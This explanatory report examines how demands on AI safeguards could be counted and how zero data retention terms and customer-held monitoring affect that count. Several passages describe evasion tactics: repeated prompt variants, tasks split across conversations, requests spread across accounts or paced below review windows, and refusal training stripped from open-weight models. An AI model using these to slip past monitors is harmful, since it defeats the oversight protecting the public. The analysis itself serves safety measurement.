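# Demands on AI safeguards that leave no record

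## What a demand on a safeguard is and how one comes to be recorded

A demand on a safeguard is an occasion that calls for the safeguard to act, whether or not it succeeds. The term is used in process safety, the discipline that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at refineries and chemical plants. The safeguard there may be a relief valve or an automatic shutdown, and plants count the demands on it because demands are more frequent than accidents and can give early warning of them. AI systems also have safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful use or behaviour. For instance, a developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or may use a filter to block them before they reach the model. Each dangerous request is a demand on those measures, and a developer could count such requests much as a refinery counts shutdowns. However, some AI use leaves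 no record, or leaves one that the developer never sees.

### Demands in a chemical plant

*Key Performance Indicators (KPI) for installed SIS* (Goteti, 2017) gives the example of a pressure vessel that a controller holds at 3 bar. If the controller's valve sticks open, the pressure rises, and at 3.75 bar an automatic trip shuts off the hydrocarbon feed. If the trip fails, a relief valve opens at 4.0 bar and sends gas to a flare. The vessel can withstand 5 bar. A demand on the trip occurs each time the pressure reaches 3.75 bar, and a demand on the relief valve occurs each time it reaches 4.0 bar.

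The design team in the example assumed that the control valve would stick once in ten years, and it was willing to accept one serious injury in 10,000 years. On average the trip fails on about 4.4% of demands and the relief valve on 1%. If the two fail independently, both fail together on 0.044% of demands, and the expected accident rate follows by multiplication:

accident rate = demand rate × chance that every safeguard fails = 0.1 × 0.00044 = 0.000044 a year

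That is one injury in about 23,000 years, well within the limit. A technician can test the trip and the valve on a bench, but the 0.1 is an assumption about how the process will behave. If the control valve actually sticks once a year, the result is one injury in about 2,300 years, a rate more than four times the limit, even though every piece of safety equipment still works as specified.

The basic reason to count demands is to compare the actual demand rate with the assumed one. *Mostly Leading Indicators*, an article from the industrial software company Hexagon, recommends this comparison because a gap between the two rates can expose risk that nobody planned for. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, from the certification firm exida, says that plants currently cannot check the assumed rate before they start operating. It finds that a wrong assumption can push hazardous events to nearly ten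 times the tolerable rate.

### The CCPS and API treatment

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, investigators called for better safety measurements across the whole industry. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) was among those that responded. Its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases with consequences, with the more severe ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 covers near misses, and Tier 4 covers how well management routines such as maintenance and training are working. Demands on safety systems are in Tier 3, along with failed inspections, small leaks and excursions beyond safe operating limits.

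CCPS counts a demand whether the safety system works or fails, as long as the event stays below the Tier 2 threshold. A relief valve that opens at its set pressure counts, and so does one that should have opened but stuck. For mechanical shutdown systems, the rule is to count each valid signal "whether or not the device actually responds". A nuisance shutdown caused by a faulty sensor does not count, because the signal is not valid.

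A trip that works is still logged as a near miss, because the process upstream of it has just used up one of its layers of protection. Such precursors are also worth measuring because single barriers often fail without anyone noticing until a second or third has failed too, according to a US National Academies study of plants that destroy chemical weapons. CCPS therefore treats a large or growing number of near misses as "warning signs" that a company should act on before a serious release.

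When a company first sets up near-miss reporting, the number of reports tends to go up. CCPS takes this initial rise as a sign of improvement, because staff have started to notice and report things they used to let pass. A rising number of reports can therefore mean that the plant is getting more dangerous or that its people are getting more careful, and one has to know whether the reporting changed over the same period to tell which.

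The count is also hard to compare between companies. CCPS calls Tier 3 indicators "too facility-specific for benchmarking" and intends them for internal use, though a site may report them locally. *Recommended Practice 754*, the American Petroleum Institute's (API) parallel standard for refining and petrochemicals, likewise treats Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for nationwide public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 as meant for individual facilities. According to API's training slides (2024), a company that follows the standard must have Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures but defines them itself, and API's annual industry survey does not collect them.

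The same slides list what makes an indicator statistically valid: a consistent definition, a minimum amount of data, something to normalise by, and a fairly stable pool of reporting companies. Releases meet these conditions reasonably well. API divides the number of releases by hours worked and multiplies by 200,000, so that large and small refineries can be compared. Demands lack a consistent definition. If two identical vessels run the same process, one with its trip set at 3.75 bar and the other at 3.9 bar, the first will log more demands. API's own survey pools leaks and fires but leaves demands out, which weakens the case for citing the oil industry as a precedent for pooling demand counts across AI companies.

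### One request, four safeguards

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective article, argues that AI deployments should learn from near misses, as industries of this kind do, and treat them "as data about the health of the deployment stack". It does not give a method for counting them. To see what such a method would have to handle, suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot to write software that steals banking passwords, and the service has four safeguards.

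The request first goes through an input classifier, a smaller model that scores prompts before they reach the main model. The classifier described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) produces only a safe or unsafe verdict with scores by category. The application around it then allows the prompt, blocks it, sends it to a larger model, asks the user to clarify, logs it, or passes it to a human. Because logging is only one of these options, a service can detect and block a dangerous request without recording that it did so. By contrast, the input check in *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, writes each decision to a trace, along with the policy that triggered it and the available evidence.

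When *SAFESHIELD* rejects a request, the main model never receives it, so the request places no demand on the model's own refusal training, just as a trip that works places no demand on the relief valve.

If the request gets through, the model may refuse it. Developers regard refusal as a safeguard in its own right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, quotes a policy from the developer Magic that lists "harm refusal" separately from "output monitoring". But a refusal is text like any other answer and sets off no alarm, so a person or another classifier has to read and label the answers before anyone can count refusals. That count would still miss successful responses in which the model replies but leaves out the harmful part. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports progress in this kind of response, which it describes as "safely completing unsafe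 requests".

Next comes an output classifier, which checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The number of demands on it depends heavily on the safeguards that come before it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a classifier called Jev on both the prompts and the responses of a language model and collected 970 responses. Of these, 196 were refusals, which skipped output review, and the other 774 might need it. But 481 of the 774 answered prompts that Jev had scored at 0.90 or higher for harmfulness, and the study's main input gate blocks every prompt scored at 0.50 or higher. With that gate on, at most 293 responses would reach output review. A developer who monitored only the output classifier would then record a steep fall in demands, even though the same users were sending the same prompts.

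The last safeguard is account monitoring, which looks for patterns across everything one customer does. A demand on it may come from several requests combined. For example, fifty questions that each look innocent can add up to a plan, and the monitor has to act on them together.

A single request makes one demand if the input classifier blocks it, but three if the classifier only logs it, the model refuses it and the account monitor later flags the user. Such overlap is likely to be common, judging by the finding that gives *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) its name. Process engineers settle a similar counting problem by convention. When an inspection finds a vessel wall too thin, CCPS records one event for the vessel, however many measurements fall short. An AI developer needs a similar rule. Counting each request once gives the number of dangerous attempts,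 while counting by layer gives the number of demands on each safeguard. The developer should not add the layer totals together.

The analogy with the plant is weakest for missed demands. A pressure gauge can show that the vessel passed 4.0 bar even if the relief valve stayed shut, so the CCPS count can include failed responses as well as successful ones. With a dangerous prompt, the instrument that detects the demand is very often the safeguard itself, so a prompt that the classifier misses looks like an ordinary prompt in the log. The failure is counted only if another layer catches the prompt or someone goes back and reads it. An AI tally that relies on a single classifier's flags therefore holds only the demands that the classifier recognised, plus its false alarms.

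### From event to statistic

For a demand to end up in a published number, five things have to happen in order:

1. The demand occurs: a dangerous request reaches a safeguard.
2. A detector runs on the request or on the answer.
3. The system stores the detector's result.
4. Someone who wants to count can read what the system stored.
5. That party reports its total, and somebody adds the totals together.

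The coverage of the count is the share of all demands that pass every step and are counted. Because the steps come in sequence, coverage is the product of the shares kept at each step. In an invented example, detectors run on 80% of demands and recognise 90% of those, systems store 75% of the results, and the companies holding them report half. Coverage is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 27%, although no single step lost more than half of what reached it.

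The 90% in that sum is the detector's detection rate, which a developer can estimate by running the detector on requests already known to be dangerous. The other losses are gaps in the record, and testing the detector will not reveal them. The four kinds of gap differ in what someone could still recover afterwards.

Some demands leave no record because no detector was running. A person using a model on a private machine may ask for something dangerous, get a refusal and close the window. The safeguard worked, but nothing classified the exchange as a demand on it, so there is no result to retrieve. Researchers can estimate how often this happens only from indirect evidence.

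In other cases a detector ran and the system discarded the result. A filter like *HaloGuard 1.0* can score and block a prompt in working memory without writing anything to disk. Past demands handled this way can't be recovered, but future ones would be easy to record, since a system can add each one to a running total without keeping the prompt.

A system may also keep the result and delete the prompt. This can happen under zero data retention, a contract term under which a provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing, if the provider still keeps the classifier's verdict. The demand is still counted, so coverage does not suffer, but nobody can check whether the flag was a false alarm or run a better classifier over the same material a year later. Nor can anyone sort the demands by cause, as Hexagon recommends for plants. After a safeguard trips, engineers work out which scenario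 set it off and compare it with the scenarios in the original hazard study, and sometimes they find one that the study missed. An AI developer left with a category and a severity score could see that cyberattack requests had doubled, but not what was new about them. Keeping the response without the prompt would only partly help. The output review in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* judged responses without seeing the prompts behind them, which is enough to block a harmful answer but may not be enough to tell what the user wanted.

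Finally, a complete record may exist in the hands of a party that does not report it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may run its own filters and keep its own logs, which the model's developer never sees. The records still exist, so a contract or a law could require the company to share the figures. The oil industry has chosen to accept this gap. Its companies log demands on their safety systems, but the American Petroleum Institute (API) does not ask for the numbers.

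### When the safeguard is gone

All four gaps can occur only when a safeguard is in place to meet the demand. Anyone can copy and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. If someone retrains such a model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, those requests place no demand on refusal training because none is left, so even perfect logging would give a count of zero.

CCPS also separates this case from demands. Its guide lists a process upset with the automatic shutdown in bypass under "discovery of a defeated safety system". Goteti's vessel shows why this separation is sensible. When the trip's pressure sensor fails, the trip can no longer act, and the protection on the vessel drops from a factor of about 2,270 to a factor of 100, below the 1,000 that the design requires. While the sensor is out, the trip logs no activations, so someone reading only that log would think that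 no demands had occurred. Plants therefore track bypasses directly, and Hexagon suggests recording how often they occur and how long they last.

One safeguard can be removed while others remain. A company might remove the refusals from an open-weight model and then host it behind an output classifier. Dangerous answers would still place demands on the classifier, probably more than before, because the model no longer refuses requests.

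## What zero data retention agreements remove and what they leave

Companies that handle confidential material, such as banks and hospitals, often want zero data retention (ZDR) terms, under which an AI provider discards their prompts and responses after processing. A dangerous request from such a customer can still enter a demand count, because the provider checks each request as it arrives and usually keeps the result. Losing the text mainly limits what the provider can learn afterwards, such as whether several requests were part of one attempt.

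### One request under OpenAI's settings

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on one of OpenAI's models, and a user asks it for software that steals banking passwords. The chatbot sends the request to OpenAI through a programming interface (API). The company's settings determine how much OpenAI then stores.

By default, OpenAI records each request and the model's response in an abuse monitoring log, along with metadata such as classifier results. It keeps the log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the material to protect its services or other people. OpenAI staff can apparently read the log, since OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the lack of staff access as a feature of ZDR.

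OpenAI also adds up signs of misuse over time. Its *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the models with the strongest hacking abilities, warns that a company may temporarily lose access to the model for all its users if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the company attaches a safety identifier (a stable code for each end user) to its requests, OpenAI can instead cut off a single user, after warnings and a human review.

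The company may instead get approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring. This setting keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse monitoring log, but product features can still store them. One of OpenAI's main interfaces stores response data for at least 30 days by default. The exchange about password theft could therefore stay on OpenAI's servers for a month without appearing in the log OpenAI uses to catch misuse.

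ZDR keeps the text out of the log too, and it turns off that storage even if the company's software requests it. Some features, such as batch jobs and fine-tuning, need stored files and fall outside the agreement. The checks continue, and OpenAI adds one for ZDR customers: the cybersecurity safeguards can block a single suspicious request immediately and return an error to the company's software. Suspicious activity also still counts towards a threshold, as it does for everyone else. A ZDR customer could therefore generate more recorded blocks than a default customer whose users send the same prompts.

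OpenAI can also move a customer to Safety Retention. It reserves the right to withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from specific customers for specific models, after notifying them in writing, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag as a possible violation and have people read it. The rest of the customer's traffic stays on the old terms. OpenAI would probably store the password request, but it would still keep no record of a dangerous request that its classifiers missed.

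Under all of these settings, OpenAI still scans images and files on arrival for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and it keeps any image that the classifier flags so that a person can check it. The law requires providers to report apparent CSAM, and no retention agreement can waive that duty. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026. That figure covers the whole company, so it can't be used to measure ZDR traffic, but it is a regular public count of one kind of harmful content.

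OpenAI offers a separate moderation classifier that companies can run on a prompt before sending it to a model, and even by default OpenAI keeps no abuse monitoring log for it. If the chatbot's operator uses the classifier to block the password request, only the operator can record the demand.

### How other providers' terms compare

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps more under ZDR than OpenAI does. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises ordinary business customers that it will delete their data within 30 days. If a classifier flags a conversation as a violation, however, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The two-year exception also applies under ZDR. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores nothing under ZDR after sending the response, except where the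 law requires it or where its automated safety systems have flagged the material. So under ZDR, OpenAI could delete the password request within moments while Anthropic kept it for two years.

Many companies reach these models through a cloud platform, which has its own rules. On Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several developers, the rules depend on the model. For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, AWS keeps all traffic for the same period and may have its own staff review what a classifier flags. AWS's *Data retention* page also lists the newer Fable 5.2 among the models that require human review. Bedrock does not retain traffic for the older Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting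 the customer picks. If a customer has forbidden all retention and calls a Fable model, Bedrock rejects the request before it reaches the model.

AWS does not pass any of the retained text to the models' developers. Anthropic's documents confirm this for Bedrock and describe the same arrangement on Google's cloud, where the retained data stays with Google. Anyone doing an industry-wide count would therefore have to get these records from the cloud companies.

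Microsoft has its own version of modified abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. As of July 2025, it let eligible customers opt out of human review but warned them that its abuse detection "may be less accurate" as a result.

| Setting | Prompts and responses kept for misuse checks | Who may read them | Classifier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | All, up to 30 days | OpenAI staff, apparently | Kept in the log |
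| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, except images flagged as possible CSAM | Reviewers, for those images only | Apparently kept |
| OpenAI, ZDR | None, except images flagged as possible CSAM | Reviewers, for those images only | Apparently kept |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged content, no period given | OpenAI reviewers | Apparently kept |
| Anthropic, standard | Up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Not specified | Up to 7 years if flagged |
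| Anthropic, ZDR | Flagged content only, up to 2 years | Not specified | Kept |
| AWS Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 | All, up to 30 days | AWS reviewers | Not specified |
| AWS Bedrock, OpenAI's proprietary models | Flagged content, up to 30 days | Automated systems | Not specified |
| AWS Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | None | Nobody | Not specified |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI, modified monitoring (2025) | None for human review | No human reviewers | Used to detect patterns |

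### Whether the classifier's result outlives the prompt

Anthropic answers this directly. Under ZDR, Anthropic "still retains User Safety classifier results" so that it can enforce its usage policy.

OpenAI's documents are less explicit, but they suggest the same thing. The ZDR terms exclude "customer content" from the log, and OpenAI describes classifier results as metadata derived from that content. Its enterprise privacy terms, which the monitoring site ConductAtlas reproduces, state that these classifications contain none of the customer's data. OpenAI also applies thresholds to ZDR customers, which it could hardly do without storing some count of earlier flags.

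OpenAI's safety alerts give an idea of what a ZDR agreement leaves. The company issues them when a model may have done something unintended, such as accessing or destroying data. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists the fields in each record, including the time, the type of problem, the model and a request number. For a ZDR request, the short description field is empty, but the customer loses no information because the description only restates the type of problem in words.

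When retention is switched off, AWS writes no request or response data to durable storage, but it does not specify whether a flag counts as such data.

Where the result is kept, the provider can still count the demand. But OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps these records under ZDR, so totaling the flags as they come in would be safer than relying on reconstructing the total later.

The count of dangerous requests is less accurate when a provider keeps only the flags. If 1,000 flags come in, a provider that has the text can read 100 of the flagged requests, find that 30 were harmless, and estimate that about 700 of the 1,000 were dangerous. Without the text, it could apply the 30% rate from customers whose prompts it keeps, but the rate may well be different for ZDR customers. For example, a bank's fraud team has good reasons to ask how criminals steal passwords, and a classifier may wrongly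 flag it more often than it does the average user.

Anthropic's ZDR terms limit this problem because Anthropic may keep flagged text and check it for false alarms. The unflagged traffic is deleted, including every dangerous request that the classifier missed. OpenAI's ZDR terms remove both flagged and unflagged text, and a provider can't search deleted traffic for new kinds of attack.

ZDR also removes the chance to run a slower or newly updated check on traffic from the past 30 days. AWS retains traffic on Bedrock for this kind of "automated offline abuse detection". The loss doesn't extend much further back, because OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete unflagged text within 30 days under their default terms too. A classifier that comes out a year later will have only flagged conversations to re-examine, whether or not the customer has ZDR.

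### When 400 demands are one campaign

The text also shows which requests belong together. In an invented example, a provider's classifier flags 1,000 dangerous requests in May, each from a different person. In June it flags another 1,000 of the same kind, but an attacker also sends 400 slight variations of one request, hoping one will get through. The classifier has a 1% chance of missing each variant, so it flags about 396 of them.

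Without linkage, the count rises about 40%, from 1,000 to 1,396, and a reader can't tell whether hundreds of new people have started making dangerous requests or one person has kept trying. With linkage, the 400 variants count as one campaign, and the number of separate efforts rises from 1,000 to 1,001.

The distinction changes the estimate of risk as well. Multiplying 400 demands by a 1% failure rate gives four expected failures. If 400 strangers had sent one request each, that would mean about four people with a dangerous answer. The attacker needs only one answer, and if the misses are independent, the chance of getting at least one is

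1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

A classifier that stops 99% of demands therefore stops only about 2% of campaigns like this one. A developer needs to count requests to know the load on the classifier, and campaigns to know how many attackers it faces.

Linkage would also help to find the four variants that got through and did the damage. They closely resemble the 396 that the classifier flagged, so an analyst with the text could find them by searching for near-copies. Under ZDR, the four variants are not retained.

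Under ZDR, a provider can still link some requests to each other. If all 400 variants arrive under one safety identifier, the provider counts 396 flags for one user and can guess what is happening without reading a prompt. But OpenAI recommends these identifiers without requiring them, and they do not carry over between its interfaces or sessions unless the company's software sends them each time. An attacker can also spread the variants across 40 accounts, ten on each, so that no account gets more than ten flags and none would reach a threshold for action of, say, 20.

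Some attacks produce no flags. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* covers a briefing where OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. If each question looks ordinary, a provider that checks them separately would record no demand, whereas one that could link them might record a demand on its account monitoring. A count that doesn't link conversations can therefore be too low when attackers split a task into pieces that look ordinary, and it can also be too high when they repeat themselves.

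### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires all prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform where Anthropic offers these models, although the cloud provider now holds the data on Bedrock and Google's cloud. The rule applies to the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use, and to the Fable models, which are the same underlying models with extra safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic was already retaining their data.

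Anthropic argues mainly that some misuse can be detected only by linking requests. It points to attackers who send hundreds of variants of a prompt, and to espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added that criminals had stolen business customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. The announcement refers to "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but gives no figure for how many cases the retained data helped to catch. The argument that checks on single requests will miss such attacks is sound, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic on how often that happens.

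By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential. The security chiefs of two customers, Databricks and Stripe, endorsed the rule in a June version of Anthropic's help page, which survives in Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, though Anthropic will naturally have picked supporters to quote.

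The objections were strongest on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that prompts to all earlier Bedrock models had stayed inside AWS, and that many companies had approved the service on that basis. At launch, customers could use Fable 5 there only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Chris Farris of the security firm Securosis wrote that AWS had given up its neutral position between customers and model developers. Customers would have to add Anthropic to their contracts as another company with access to their data, and a healthcare user asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement US law requires for sharing patient records. Farris also criticised the lack of warning, because the data-sharing option went live at the same minute as the models, leaving security teams no time to block it.

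Three days after the launch, Anthropic had AWS withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. The withdrawal was unrelated to the retention dispute, and the models later returned. AWS has since changed the arrangement that Farris objected to, and now keeps the data and does any human review itself. This resolves the complaint about a new party seeing the prompts, but it does not help a company whose own obligations rule out any retention by an outside provider.

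Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that the retention requirement had kept financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own internal use. The effect on safety is mixed. If a bank can't use Fable 5 and stays with an older model under ZDR, Anthropic can generally keep only the bank's flagged text, not the 30 days of full traffic that the rule was meant to secure. However, the older model is also less useful to an attacker.

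OpenAI put competitive pressure on the rule in August, when it promised to keep offering ZDR for its frontier models. It did not dispute Anthropic's diagnosis, and acknowledged in its announcement that its existing checks for ZDR customers judge each interaction separately and that some serious risks show up only across several. The companies disagreed about whether the provider has to hold the text to look across interactions. OpenAI's answer was Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems review records that OpenAI staff cannot read.

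Anthropic moved in the same direction in September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with ZDR. Willing's headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, which includes models from November, still sets 30 days as the default. The exemption covers the Fable models but not Mythos. Customers may use it only for internal business applications, although some products built on Claude can extend it to their eligible business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. Its real-time classifiers still check all exempt traffic, so Anthropic can still count the demands they recognise.

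On Bedrock, the exemption runs until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to keep all of these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

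## Monitoring that runs on records the customer keeps

OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September. In the main version of each, the customer stores the text, the provider's software reviews it, and the customer's staff investigate whatever looks suspicious. Counting demands on the safeguards would therefore require information from both the provider and the customer, because the provider may know how many alerts there were, but only the customer knows which ones were real. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to publish totals.

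### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI started rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy that summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. The early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A customer with a ZDR agreement first sets up its own cloud storage. After that, the system works roughly as follows:

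1. A user sends a request, the model answers, and a safety classifier checks the exchange.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the text and writes it to the customer's storage.
3. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not delete it earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
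4. Automated review looks for patterns across related exchanges, such as repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, several accounts working together, or an AI agent that carries on after someone tells it to stop.
5. If the review finds a pattern, OpenAI receives a category and a severity, and the customer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides from the category and severity whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records, and can send OpenAI the text if it wants to appeal.

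Customers can also manage their own encryption keys, so that OpenAI's key alone can't open a record. But OpenAI's software still has to read the text to review it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, stresses that a promise about what employees can see doesn't cover what the company's systems can see. Protected hardware is one way to back up the promise about employees.

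Step 2 limits what the system can find. If Convective's account is complete, the pattern review covers only exchanges that a classifier already found suspicious, plus a sample of the rest. Suppose an attacker asks two ordinary-looking questions in separate conversations, and the classifier refers neither. The review can then link them only if both are in the sample. If the sample were a random 1% of traffic, the chance would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A classifier that refers even mildly suspicious exchanges would do much better, so the number of alerts depends heavily on where OpenAI sets the threshold for referral.

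OpenAI also has a variant called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", in which it stores the text itself, keeping flagged content and a sample of requests in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Its staff do not read these logs unless the law requires it, apart from the image checks that apply under every setting. As with Safety Retention, OpenAI can move specific customers to this variant for specific models after notifying them in writing. Private Retention seems to be the option OpenAI previewed in August, when it said the customer would control the keys and its own staff would have no copy.

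Private Retention would make some counting easier. Because the records are in one place, OpenAI could run a new classifier over all of these customers' stored exchanges, which is harder to arrange when each customer has its own storage. But OpenAI still couldn't have a person check which alerts were false. Private Retention also works with only three of OpenAI's interfaces, and excludes some that customers can use under ZDR, such as image generation and live speech.

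OpenAI had planned to publish a technical white paper in September, and its documentation now directs customers to an appendix of that paper for more on Private Retention.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November. Customers have to apply, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying does not guarantee access.

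The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and decides who can read them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then analyse "a rolling window of traffic". This appears to mean all the customer's recent traffic, whereas OpenAI's system stores only flagged and sampled exchanges. If so, Anthropic's system is more likely to link two questions that each look ordinary.

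The monitoring looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. Pogorelec gives the example of an operation against about 50 organisations, described in Anthropic's September threat report. In that operation, one AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can fetch it from their storage or through a programming interface, and feed it into the software they already use to track security alerts. The team then looks at the underlying conversations and decides what to do, without any Anthropic employee having to review the case.

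Anthropic has not announced that it receives a count of these cases, but it may well be able to produce one. It runs the detection for customers on its own platform, so its software could count cases as it creates them. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ordinary ZDR agreements. The new system adds monitoring across requests to those checks, so Anthropic probably still has a count of individual flagged requests, though it has not confirmed this for customers in the beta.

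The cloud provider operates the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, so Anthropic would need figures from Amazon and Google to give a total for its own models. It would presumably need Microsoft's figures too once Microsoft's cloud is supported.

### What one alert stands for

Both systems look for patterns, so the number of alerts is closer to the number of campaigns than to the number of requests. For example, the attacker who sent 400 variants of one prompt might produce one alert instead of 396 flags. If each campaign produces one alert, the number of alerts is a better measure of how many attackers there are.

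The length of the review window affects whether the software detects a slow campaign. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted at the time of the announcement that Anthropic had not given the length, which makes it hard to work out what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out. Suppose the window is 30 days and the software needs ten related requests to raise an alert. An attacker who sends one request every four days never has more than eight in the window, so the campaign goes uncounted. An attacker who sends ten a day for three months might produce one alert or several, depending on whether the software treats later activity as part of the same case.

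If someone steals credentials from five customers and uses them all in one operation, each customer may receive its own alert about records in its own storage. OpenAI might notice five signals in the same category in the same week, but it could not compare the text to see whether one person was responsible. Neither company has described a way to link conversations across customers, so a total would show five campaigns instead of one.

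### A false alarm at a bank

Suppose a bank employs someone to break into its systems, which is a normal way to test security. In three conversations over one week, this tester asks a model the kind of questions an attacker would ask. The monitoring links the conversations and raises an alert.

If the bank uses Private Safety Processing, OpenAI records one signal, such as a cyberattack category with high severity. The bank reads the full alert, sees that the tester had permission, and closes it as a false alarm. OpenAI's figure doesn't change, because the verdict is in the bank's own records. The bank can send OpenAI a correction, and has good reason to if OpenAI has restricted its access, but little reason to if OpenAI took no action.

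Corrections would therefore come mostly from cases where OpenAI acted, which would bias its figures. Suppose OpenAI receives 200 signals, 60 of them false alarms. It restricts access in 20 of those 60 cases, and the customers appeal successfully every time. OpenAI would then believe that 180 signals were real and that its false alarm rate was 10%, when the true figures are 140 and 30%. The error would probably be worst for low-severity signals, because OpenAI is less likely to act on them and customers are less likely to appeal.

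With Anthropic's system, the alert goes to the bank's security team, who close it. Anthropic has not described any way for the team to send back its verdict. If Anthropic counts Safety Cases, its total stays one too high, while the bank's is correct. The false alarm may also recur the next time the bank runs a test because, according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not train its classifiers on the conversations.

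The bank is still the best judge of this alert. An outside reviewer who read all three conversations might not be able to tell an authorised test from a real attack, but the bank can look up who the tester is. Many of the regulated firms that Anthropic consulted also wanted their own people to do the review, because only those people are cleared to see certain legal or financial material. However, the verdicts stay with the firms that made them, which is a problem for an industry-wide count.

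### Why the figures would be hard to compare

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case while the vendor holds the alert. He thought the design was feasible but would be hard to verify. OpenAI can count its signals but can't read the text behind them, and a customer can check only its own alerts. An outside auditor would need both OpenAI's index and the customer's records, and neither company has announced that it will give auditors that access.

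The DeepLearning.AI comparison criticized both companies for not disclosing their criteria for calling activity unsafe and not publishing independent audits of their designs. It appeared before OpenAI's rollout and Anthropic's beta, so some of the missing technical detail may now be available. But even full design documentation would not show an outsider whether a particular month's alerts were correct.

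The monitoring is also optional for many customers, and Anthropic lets them choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. When a customer changes its settings, its count of flags and alerts can change even if its use of the model hasn't. For example, a company might get 50 single-request flags a month under plain ZDR, then turn on pattern monitoring and get ten pattern alerts as well. Its total would rise by 20%, to 60, even though the ten alerts might be about the same requests as the 50 flags.

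Customers who choose the monitoring are probably unusual. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security pointed out that this is a self-selected group of large buyers. Their staff and defences against misuse probably differ from those of a small software company, so a demand rate measured at these firms would be a poor guide to the rest of the market.

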